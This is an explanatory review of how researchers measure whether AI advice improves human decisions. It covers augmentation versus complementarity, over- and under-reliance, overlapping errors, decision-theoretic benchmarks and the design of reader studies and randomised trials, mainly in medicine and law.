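# Measuring whether AI advice improves the human decisions it informs

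## What does it mean for AI advice to improve a decision?

AI advice is a prediction, classification or recommendation that a computer system gives to a person who makes the decision. For example, a doctor may see a suggested diagnosis, a judge may see a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, and a recruiter may see a ranking of applicants. Researchers in medicine, law, psychology and computer science study whether people decide better with such advice than without it. The system's accuracy alone does not determine whether the advice helps, because people may ignore good advice, follow bad advice or already know what the advice tells them.

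Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians written cases and gave half of them access to GPT-4, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions). Physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% per case, compared with 74% for those without it. The margin of error for the difference ran from 4 points lower with GPT-4 to 8 points higher. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on the same cases.

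### Three performances and two standards

The trial compares unassisted decisions (made by people without AI advice) with assisted decisions (made by people with AI advice) and with AI alone (the system's output, taken as the decision). Physicians in the unassisted group could still search Google and consult medical reference services, as they would at work.

Advice can succeed by either of two standards. Augmentation means that assisted decisions are better than unassisted ones. Complementarity means that assisted decisions are better than both unassisted decisions and those of the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls complementarity "synergy" and describes an experiment with two tasks that used the same interface and AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right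 55% of the time unassisted and 69% of the time with advice, which is augmentation without complementarity. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time unassisted and 90% of the time with advice, which meets both standards.

The right standard depends on the alternatives. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation is the right test where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Courts are a clear example. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) stress in *Man and Machine* that a human adjudicator makes the final decision whether or not an algorithm has supplied a risk score. If a judge must decide anyway, a rise in accuracy from 55% to 69% is a gain, and the software's 73% accuracy alone only shows how much more the judge could have gained from its advice. A website that wants to remove fake hotel reviews, by contrast, could let the software decide. Adding people would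 lower accuracy by four points, and the website would have to pay their wages.

It can be hard to tell from an experiment whether AI alone is a real option. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their trial as a case for diagnosis without physicians, partly because clinicians had selected and summarised the information in each case. The 92% therefore depends on work that somebody would still have to do for a real patient.

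### Answers corrected and answers spoiled

People can misuse AI advice in two ways. Over-reliance is following wrong advice when their own judgement would have been right, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice when their own judgement is wrong.

In an invented example, a person and an AI separately judge 100 cases as "ill" or "well". The person gets 70 right and the AI gets 75 right, but the person is right on some cases that the AI gets wrong.

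| Person unassisted | AI alone | Cases | Right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 (9 spoiled) |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 (12 corrected) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 73 |

With the advice, the person corrects 12 wrong answers and spoils 9 right ones, for a net gain of 3. Cases that the person gets right both times add equally to both scores, and cases that stay wrong add nothing to either. Only the changed answers count, so for any set of cases:

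change in accuracy = (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) ÷ number of cases

The 9 spoiled answers are over-reliance. Under-reliance accounts for 8 of the answers that stay wrong, where the AI was right but the person didn't follow it. Someone who always knew which side to take in a disagreement would have scored 90. The person in the table followed the AI in 12 of the 20 disagreements where it was right and in 9 of the 15 where it was wrong, which is 60% both times. Anyone who follows advice at the same rate *r* whether it is right or wrong scores 70 + *r* × (75 − 70), which is between the two solo scores. In two-answer problems like these, complementarity requires a person to follow good advice at a higher rate than bad advice.

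In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) asked 216 physicians and senior medical students to diagnose difficult cases, first without and then with one of two diagnostic programs. The participants' lists included the correct diagnosis in 764 cases (39.5%) before the consultation and 879 (45.4%) after it. The correct diagnosis appeared only after the consultation in 232 cases and dropped off the list in 117, about half as many, for a net gain of 115.

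The researchers could count gains and losses separately because each participant judged each case twice. However, a second look can change an answer even without advice from a program. A trial that gives advice to one group and withholds it from another, as Goh and colleagues did, avoids this problem but measures only the net effect.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, is one source of spoiled answers. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring advice, adopts a definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a mistaken instruction. *Automation bias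 in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors, found both. Participants made 58.8% fewer errors with the software than without it when it was correct, and 86.6% more when it was incorrect. The net effect therefore depends on how often the software fails. If errors were equally common in both sorts of case without the software, the warnings would do more harm than good once the software was wrong in about four cases out of ten.

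### What can get better

AI advice might improve a person's judgement, such as their answer to a test case, without improving anything else. It might also change the action the person takes, the outcome for whoever the decision affects, or the time and money spent on the decision.

Researchers faced this problem when evaluating medical scans. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991) sorts the possible benefits of a scan into six levels: the technical quality of the image, the accuracy of the reading, the effect on the referring doctor's thinking, the effect on the treatment plan, the patient's outcome, and the costs and benefits to society. Success at a lower level is necessary for success at a higher one but does not guarantee it. A doctor may reach a better diagnosis but prescribe the same drug, or change the drug without improving the patient's outcome. The link between judgement and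 action is even looser in court. Judges may weigh deterrence and retribution alongside risk, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe, so a more accurate estimate of risk may not change the sentence.

Whether AI advice improves a decision can also depend on the conditions in which it is used. National Academies Press' *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* distinguishes efficacy, the benefit of a test under ideal conditions, from effectiveness, its benefit in ordinary practice. A study in which clinicians spend an hour on prepared cases, with no patients waiting, is closer to ideal conditions than to ordinary practice.

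Savings of time and money do not fit the ladder, because advice can save either without improving accuracy. An employer who reaches equally good decisions in half the time still benefits. Goh and colleagues found that physicians spent a median of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without, a difference too uncertain to count as a saving. Grove and Meehl (1996) argue in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that when a formula and an expert are equally accurate, the formula should be preferred because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

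### Right by what standard, and at what cost

To call an answer corrected, a researcher needs a reference standard, which is whatever the study treats as the right answer. It may be a laboratory test, a later event such as a rearrest, or the verdict of an expert panel. Goh and colleagues had expert physicians grade each response against a scoring guide without knowing which group it came from. Expert verdicts let a study examine reasoning as well as conclusions, but the graders have to agree with one another and be independent of the people being tested.

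A 1941 study by Wittman lacked that independence. It compared a 30-item scale with psychiatrists' forecasts of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The psychiatric staff made their forecasts at a meeting before treatment, and staff judged each patient's outcome at a meeting afterwards. Grove and Meehl infer that the forecasts probably influenced those judgements, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were. Even so, among patients who went into remission, the scale had predicted the result for 90%, compared with 52% for the psychiatrists. The same bias can arise in a study of AI advice if the experts who set its reference standard have already seen the AI's output.

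Even with a perfect reference standard, a single accuracy figure can mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of a group in which fewer than 5% of people reoffend. A model that never predicts reoffending would be right more than 95% of the time but would be useless. Researchers therefore report both sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom a decision-maker correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the decision-maker correctly clears. The model that never predicts reoffending has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

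Advice often raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, or the reverse. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that doctors without advice have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. They find 70 of the ill patients and raise 90 false alarms, so their overall accuracy is 88%. With advice, their sensitivity rises to 85% and their specificity falls to 85%. They now find 85 of the ill patients but raise 135 false alarms, and their overall accuracy falls to 85%.

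The advice has spoiled more answers than it has corrected, so by that count it has done harm. But it has also led to 15 more ill patients being identified, along with 45 more false alarms, and anyone who thinks a missed illness is more than three times as bad as a false alarm should welcome it. No experiment can determine how much worse a missed illness is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly argue that where to set the line between "high risk" and "low risk" is a normative choice, not an empirical one. A study that reports an improvement without stating how it weighs the two errors still weighs them implicitly, usually equally.

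### How researchers came to the question

Researchers were comparing formulas with experts long before AI advice existed. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 former prisoners by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each man's favour. According to Grove and Meehl, prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting success on parole and markedly worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable fraction of the cases undecided.

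The psychologist Paul Meehl turned such comparisons into a general question in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) specifies that the possible outcomes are few, the expert has at least the data that the formula has, and only average performance counts. Meehl found about 20 studies, and the formula did at least as well as the expert in essentially all of them. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 found the two roughly equal and 8 favoured the expert.

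Recht argues that the terms of the comparison nearly guarantee this result. An expert who has only the recorded data has no basis for distinguishing people whose data are identical. For each group of such people, the prediction that will be right most often is the more common outcome, which is what a formula that counts past outcomes predicts. As long as the future resembles the past, the expert can match the formula but cannot beat it on average.

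The argument allows that an expert may do better with information the formula lacks. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Such information is also the most obvious way for an assisted decision to beat AI alone. But in most of the 136 studies, the experts had extra information and still seldom beat the formula.

Meehl asked whether formulas or clinicians predict better, and he and Grove had little patience with clinicians who replied that they used both. Grove and Meehl point out that if a formula predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. But a committee that sees the formula's prediction before it votes is following a third procedure, with an accuracy of its own. At least one early review, by Sawyer in 1966, considered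 this procedure. Rorer, in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, cites it for the finding that formulas predicted better even than experts who had been shown the formula's prediction. The finding counts against complementarity, but it doesn't show whether the experts had improved on their own unassisted judgement.

Other psychologists studied advice directly. In a typical experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then revises their own. The researcher measures how much the estimate changed, which shows how much the advice influenced the participant but not whether it made the estimate better or worse.

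Aviation researchers came closer to testing the person and the aid together, because cockpits already had automated aids. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 students in a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Students with the aid had much lower response rates than those who relied on the instruments alone. A related report, *Automation*, compares performance on identical events with and without an aid. People with the aid made omission errors when it failed, but they did modestly better on the events where it worked.

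Medical researchers usually tested the software by itself. For *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems*, ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients, and the researchers entered the details into four programs and scored the resulting lists of diagnoses. In 1999, Friedman and colleagues complained that most studies still emphasised the accuracy of the computer alone and did not have clinicians use it directly.

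## Why can accurate advice leave decisions no better?

Testing software on its own shows how often its advice is right. Whether the advice improves a person's decisions also depends on how often it is right when the person would have been wrong, and on whether the person can recognise those cases.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a person and an AI separately answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The person gets 700 right and the AI gets 800 right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is right 80% of the time whether or not the person is.

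| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Person wrong | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The person then sees the AI's answers. Where the two agree, the person has no reason to change, so 560 answers stay right and 60 stay wrong. Everything depends on the other 380 cases. Let *r* be the share of the 240 on which the person adopts the AI's correct answer, and let *k* be the share of the 140 on which the person wrongly gives up their own. Then:

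assisted correct answers = 560 + 240*r* + 140(1 − *k*)

Augmentation requires more than 700 correct answers, which means that the person must correct more answers than they spoil:

240*r* > 140*k*

This standard is easy to meet, because the AI offers more corrections than mistakes. A person who accepts 60% of the good advice gains 144 correct answers, more than the 140 they would lose by accepting all of the bad advice. The advice does harm only if the person accepts bad advice much more often than good advice. For example, someone who accepts 90% of the bad advice and 50% of the good ends up with 694 correct answers, six fewer than without the advice.

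Complementarity requires more than 800 correct answers, which gives a different condition:

140(1 − *k*) > 240(1 − *r*)

To beat the AI, the person must reject wrong advice more times than they reject correct advice, even though correct advice is more common in their disagreements. If *r* is 80% and *k* is 40%, the person makes 84 good overrides and 48 bad ones, and scores 836. If *r* is below about 42%, the person cannot beat the AI even if they keep all their own right answers.

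Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad never beats the AI, as in the earlier 100-case example. When *r* equals *k*, the total is 700 + 100*r*, which reaches 800 only if the person copies the AI every time.

The overall rate at which people follow advice is a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. These people are right in every case if they override only the AI's errors, but in only a third of cases if they override only its correct advice.

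*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, so they were right on about 64%, 11 points below the AI. Their accuracy rose from about 62% in the first of the four experimental conditions to 67% in the last. But agreeing with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, would have produced almost exactly the same pattern, and that alone could never raise their accuracy above 75%.

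*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found the same problem in fact-checking. The kinds of assistance that helped people most when the AI's verdict was right also hurt them most when it was wrong, and overall accuracy did not rise. Only showing people the evidence and search results without the verdict helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong, which in the terms of the example means it raised *r* without raising *k*.

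### When the errors overlap

It is optimistic to assume that the person and the AI make errors independently, because a blurred scan or a misleading document may lead both to the wrong answer. In the next table, their separate scores stay at 700 and 800, but the number of cases both get wrong varies. The last column shows the score of a person who follows 80% of the good advice and 40% of the bad.

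| Both wrong | Both right | Only AI right | Only person right | Best possible score | Score with *r* = 80%, *k* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 | 860 |
| 60 (independent) | 560 | 240 | 140 | 940 | 836 |
| 150 | 650 | 150 | 50 | 850 | 800 |
| 200 | 700 | 100 | 0 | 800 | 780 |

A person with the same skill at judging advice gets 36 more answers right than the AI when their errors are independent, but only ties with the AI when both are wrong on the same 150 cases. In the bottom row, the person is never right when the AI is wrong, so every override is a mistake. The AI's accuracy and the person's are the same in every row, so a researcher who measured only those would miss the difference.

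Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much human and AI errors overlapped on questions about knowledge, long documents, facts and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small language model, was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority answer of several people was right on 49.9%. The majority answer was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, compared with roughly 15% if their errors had been independent. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it could therefore have added 8.9 points to the AI's score. The best rule tested, which chose between them based on how confident each was, added 0.4 points. The AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when a person should take over.

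### The No Free Lunch theorem

Better measures of confidence do not fully solve this problem. Even when the person and the AI each give an accurate probability, no rule such as averaging the two or following whichever is more certain is safe on every task, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

They assume that each party gives a probability that the answer is "yes", and that each party is calibrated, so the answer is "yes" in exactly 70% of the cases to which a party gives a 70% probability. A party deciding alone answers "yes" whenever its probability is above 50%. A collaboration rule uses only the parties' probabilities and always gives the same answer for the same combination. The measure of success is the share of correct answers.

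Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate party on any set of cases. This requirement is much weaker than complementarity, but they prove that, ties aside, a reliable rule must always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain.

An example built by the method of their proof shows how averaging can fail. It has 1,200 cases in three groups. The person cannot tell the top group from the middle one, and the AI cannot tell the top group from the bottom one.

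| Cases | Correct answer | Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Yes | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 200 | No | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 700 | No | 0% | 30% | 15% |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. Of 1,200 cases, the person is right on 1,000 and the AI on 900. Averaging their estimates gives "no" every time, which is also right on 900. If we add another 1,200 cases in which the person and the AI swap roles, each is right on 1,900 of the 2,400 cases (79%), but averaging is right on only 1,800 (75%).

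The probabilities contain enough information for a perfect score. Someone who had studied past results would know that the answer is always "yes" when one party gives 60% and the other gives 30%. Calibration shows how far to trust each party alone, but not how far to trust one given what the other has said.

The exception for cases where the AI is completely certain is useful. Someone who follows the AI in those cases and the person in all others would get 2,100 of the 2,400 cases right (87.5%). Peng and colleagues point to tennis and soccer, where officials leave some line and offside calls to a machine.

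The theorem shows that every rule for blending the two parties' judgements does badly on some set of cases, but it doesn't show how common such cases are, so complementarity may still be possible on any particular task. Better guarantees are possible if the parties' errors are independent, or if someone has learned from past cases when each party is right. The result also depends on scoring performance by counting right answers. If the score is the squared error of a probability, averaging the two parties' probabilities never does worse than the worse party. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two possible answers.

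An experiment could give people calibrated probabilities from an AI on several tasks, including some where averaging the AI's estimates with their own does better than either alone and others where it does worse than both. People who simply average should do well on the first kind of task and badly on the second. If they don't know how their judgements relate to the AI's, a record of past disagreements should help them more than further information about their own or the AI's confidence.

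Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask how much a person must know about an AI to benefit from it safely. In their model, the person knows how their own estimates relate to the truth and to the AI's estimates, but knows only a minimum for how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. If the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the person is sure to benefit from adjusting their own estimate slightly towards the new information in the AI's. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the benefit is guaranteed only when the AI is good enough or the person's own estimates are poor enough. The result concerns augmentation, because the comparison is with the person alone.

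Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. On a set of 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96, and the cautious rule produced no measurable gain. On predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and the rule reduced the squared error by about 3%. Both results for the rule are relative to human forecasts that the researchers had already corrected statistically, which are harder to improve on than the raw forecasts.

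### Counting the same evidence twice

Overlap can also make advice harmful. A doctor may notice an abnormal test result and then see an AI recommendation based largely on the same result. If the doctor treats the recommendation as independent confirmation, they count the test twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences of this mistake and cites evidence of it in financial decisions and among radiologists.

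In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. The world contains many small clues, of which the person sees some and the AI sees some. The more clues a source has, the higher its precision, which is the inverse of the variance of its error. Three precisions matter: τ₀ for what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's clues and τ_A for the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how precise each source is, and their only mistake is to treat the two as independent. The expected losses are:

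person alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

assisted person = 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The term containing λ is the extra loss from overlap, and it is zero when all the AI's clues are new to the person. The table below applies these formulas with τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and an overlap of two-thirds. It also includes an ideal user, who has the same information but correctly accounts for the overlap. Lower losses are better.

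| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Assisted person | Ideal user | Best option in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.49 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | Assisted person |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.41 | AI alone |

Amin and colleagues call the top row impairment. The weak AI provides a little new information, but double counting harms the person's decisions more than that information helps them. The middle row is complementarity. The bottom row is automation, where the AI alone does better than the person with its advice. The advice still improves the person's decisions, but the person misuses it and doesn't get its full benefit. The ideal user does better than both the person and the AI in every row.

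The pattern depends on the overlap. If the person already has less than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI helps, and complementarity lasts until the AI is strong enough to do better alone. If the overlap is somewhat above half, an improving AI passes through all three stages in the table. Above a higher threshold, which is 75% with these numbers, complementarity never occurs, so whichever of the two is better should work alone.

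Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually outperform people assisted by AI if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This conclusion depends on the model's users, who double count information they share with the AI. A real doctor may also give the AI too little weight, which would offset some of the double counting. The model also holds the overlap between the person's information and the AI's fixed as AI improves, on the grounds that a better AI draws more clues from the same pool, but new sensors or records could change that pool.

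The model is easy to test in a laboratory because a researcher can decide which clues participants and the AI see. If the AI's accuracy stays constant, its advice should help less when participants have already seen more of its clues. Advice from a weak AI should help participants who have seen fewer than half of its clues and harm those who have seen many more than half. If double counting causes the harm, telling participants which clues the AI used should reduce it.

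### Comparing people with an ideal user

A ceiling such as the 940 in the thousand-case example is too high a standard for people, because reaching it takes hindsight. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing people with an ideal user who sees the same case, unassisted answer and advice. The ideal user knows how often the unassisted answer and the advice are each right in cases of that kind, and follows whichever is right more often.

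In the thousand cases, suppose the 380 disagreements are of two recognisable kinds. In 200 routine cases, the AI is right 180 times. In 180 unusual cases, the person's own answer is right 120 times. The ideal user follows the AI in every routine case and their own answer in every unusual one, scoring 560 + 180 + 120 = 860. An actual person might follow the AI in 170 of the routine cases and 60 of the unusual ones. If those cases are random within each kind, the person can expect to score 816.

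| Decision-maker | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI alone (better than the person alone) | 800 |
| Actual person with advice | 816 |
| Ideal user restricted to following the AI 230 times | 850 |
| Ideal user | 860 |

The actual person achieves complementarity, but gains only 16 of the 60 extra correct answers available. Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall of 44 into two parts. Reliance loss accounts for 10 answers. The person follows the AI in 230 disagreements when the ideal number is 200, and would lose 10 answers even if they chose the best 230 in which to follow it. Discrimination loss accounts for the other 34, which the person loses by following the AI in the wrong cases.

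Even the ideal user follows wrong advice in 20 routine cases and rejects correct advice in 60 unusual ones. In hindsight, the 20 count as over-reliance and the 60 as under-reliance, although nobody with the same information could have done better. Guo and colleagues therefore use "over-reliance" to mean following the AI more often overall than the ideal user would.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal user would barely have improved on it, which left almost no room to show complementarity. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI of similar accuracy. They scored higher with the AI than either people or the AI did alone, but explanations of the AI's answers brought no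 further gain, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this did little harm. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

The distinction suggests different remedies. If people rely on an AI too much or too little overall, telling them its accuracy should help. If they rely on it in the wrong cases, they need to know where it fails. An experiment could try each remedy and check whether the matching loss falls, but the hotel-review data suggest the results may not be so neat. People who learned the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw its answers explained with a heat map, while reliance loss was similar in the two groups. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

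Estimating the ideal user's score is also difficult. If every case is a unique piece of text, there are no repeated cases to show how often each source is right, and an ideal user fitted to those data is in effect given the answers. Guo and colleagues used this estimate for their main results, so they probably exaggerate how much better people could have done. They report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases.

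### The value of new information

The ideal user also provides a way to measure what an AI adds. The value of the AI's information to a person is the best score possible with both the AI's output and the person's judgement, minus the best score possible with that judgement alone. This value can be close to zero for an accurate AI that repeats what an expert already knows.

The value of AI advice to a decision-maker can also be larger than the value of the AI by itself. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. Flags from both raise it to 83.1%.

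*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to an existing study of deepfakes (videos faked with AI). The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information, and people's unassisted judgements carried about 15%. The decisions people made after seeing the AI's predictions carried only about 30%, so most of the information in the predictions went unused.

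If advice helps by adding information people lack, then an AI with more of that information should help more than an equally accurate AI with less. The same researchers tested this with 421 people, who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. They disguised two of the six facts about each house so that participants could not interpret them. One AI used all six facts, with noise added to limit its accuracy, and the other used only the four that participants understood. The AIs' average errors were almost equal, at 14.3% and 14.5%. The AI with the extra facts reduced participants' average error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other. The difference was in the predicted direction but small, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

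Explanations helped more when they highlighted the facts that gave the AI information people lacked. The better-informed AI reduced the error by 6.94 points when these highlights were added to a standard explanation, compared with 5.88 for the standard explanation alone and 5.96 for no explanation. The researchers had built the information gap into the task, so the result shows that people can use such help when the gap is known. In most real decisions, someone would first have to find out what information the AI has that the person lacks.

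## What kind of study can show that advice helped?

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a program that marks suspicious areas on scans helps its radiologists. It could test the program on old scans in an afternoon or follow real patients for years. The table lists the main kinds of study and the main threat to each.

| Design | What it can establish | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| AI tested on stored data | Accuracy of AI alone | New cases differ from stored ones |
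| Same person answers each case before and after advice | Which answers change once the advice appears | Practice and a second look |
| Crossover reader study | Difference between assisted and unassisted readings of the same cases | Memory of cases |
| Parallel trial, randomised by person | Net effect of giving people the advice | Chance differences between small groups |
| Trial randomised by case | Effect of showing advice on some of a person's cases | Spillover from assisted to unassisted cases |
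| Trial randomised by site | Effect of introducing advice across a workplace | Too few sites |
| Staggered roll-out | Effect of introducing advice in ordinary use | Trends over time |

### Reading the same cases twice

A test on stored scans measures only how the AI performs by itself. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) warn in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* that small differences between a system's training data and the patients it later serves can change that performance significantly. For some image-reading software, manufacturers must also show that the device improves the performance of the clinicians who interpret the images, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022).

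In the simplest study with people, each radiologist reads a scan, sees the program's marks and may then revise the reading, much as the physicians did in Friedman and colleagues' study. The assisted answer always comes second, so it also benefits from practice and extra time. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* (Nuutinen and Leskelä, 2023) covers 29 experiments, and in at least ten of them the unassisted reading always came first.

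A crossover study varies the order in which people work with and without AI. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, each reader interpreted half the cases with AI and half without. A month later, they read the same cases with the conditions swapped. Any practice gained between the two sessions therefore helped assisted and unassisted readings about equally.

Radiology researchers call this a multi-reader multi-case study. Using many readers and many cases makes the result less likely to depend on the habits of a few people or on a set of cases that happens to suit the program. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* distinguishes fully crossed studies, in which every reader interprets every case, from split-plot studies, in which groups of readers interpret different sets of cases.

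The main threat is memory. A radiologist who remembers where the program put its mark still has some of its advice during the unassisted reading, so the study will understate the benefit. Researchers therefore leave a gap, called a washout period, between the two readings. In the experiments that Nuutinen and Leskelä reviewed, it ranged from a few hours to two months. They cite a recommendation of at least two weeks, but warn that readers may remember difficult cases for much longer. During a very long gap, however, readers may gain experience or change their criteria. *Bringing light to the reading room*, a study of lighting, used a gap of more than six months.

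Showing each case to a reader only once avoids the problem. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, 107 radiologists each read 60 cases in four randomly ordered blocks of 15, with or without AI and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers could compare each reader's accuracy with and without AI, but couldn't see which answers the advice had changed.

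Reader studies are practical partly because researchers can choose the cases. If five in 1,000 people screened have cancer, a trial needs 40,000 people to include 200 cancers, whereas a reader study can take 200 from an archive. The FDA accepts that a trial in real clinics may be impractical when a disease is rare. But readers who know that a set contains many cancers may flag more cases than they would at work, and no patient is harmed if they are wrong.

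### Randomising people, cases or sites

The unit of randomisation is the person, single case or whole site randomly assigned to have advice or not. The choice of unit affects the estimand, which is the exact quantity the study is designed to estimate.

In a parallel trial randomised by person, some radiologists always have the program and others never do. The trial estimates the effect of giving a radiologist the program for its whole duration. Nobody has to read a case twice, and nobody's assisted readings can influence their unassisted ones. However, one group may by chance contain better radiologists, so the trial needs many radiologists.

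Randomising by case needs fewer radiologists, because each reads some scans with advice and others without. The main risk is spillover, where advice on some scans changes how a radiologist reads the rest. Suppose radiologists who never use the program are right on 70% of scans. Others use it on half their scans and are right on 80% of those. If they have learned from using it to spot a sign they used to miss, they may also be right on 75% of the scans they read without it. The trial would then show a gain of 5 points, although the program has raised accuracy on assisted scans by 10.

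Spillover can also exaggerate the benefit if people who depend on the marks become careless on scans without them. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) consider the effect of giving advice on every case rather than on none. They prove that a simple comparison of assisted and unassisted cases misestimates this effect whenever each extra exposure to advice pushes later results in the same direction.

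A trial that randomises at two levels can detect spillover. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) tested a chatbot that patients could use before seeing a physician. The trial randomly assigned two-thirds of the physicians to have some patients with the chatbot, then gave it to a random half of those physicians' patients. This left two groups of patients without the chatbot: those whose physicians also saw chatbot users, and those whose physicians never did. A larger difference between these groups than chance would produce is evidence of spillover.

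Colleagues can influence one another too. They may share opinions of the program, or compete for intensive-care beds if it recommends more admissions. Wang and Baiocchi note that researchers may then need to randomise whole sites, which leaves few units to compare. If two of a trial's four hospitals get the program, one unusually good hospital could determine the result, even if each hospital treats thousands of patients.

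Hospitals often introduce a system in stages, so researchers can compare sites that already have it with sites that are still waiting. The roll-out is a stepped-wedge trial if the order is random, but if managers choose the order, the sites that start first may be the most eager or the best staffed.

In either kind of roll-out, more of the assisted cases come late in the study, so trends over time can look like effects of the advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. Patient mortality did not change over more than 100,000 scans, but scan volume rose by 16% and each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled. Simply comparing outcomes before and after the program arrived would mix its effect with that of a heavier workload. Comparing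 sites in the same month removes trends they all share, but not changes that affect only some sites, such as a new manager or an influx of sicker patients.

### Compared with what?

The unassisted group should have the tools that people normally use. If the unassisted physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial had worked from memory instead of searching as usual, GPT-4 could have received credit for facts that any search would have found. In 22 of the 29 experiments that Nuutinen and Leskelä reviewed, clinicians saw no background information about the patient, such as a medical history. Advice may look more useful when people lack information they would have at work.

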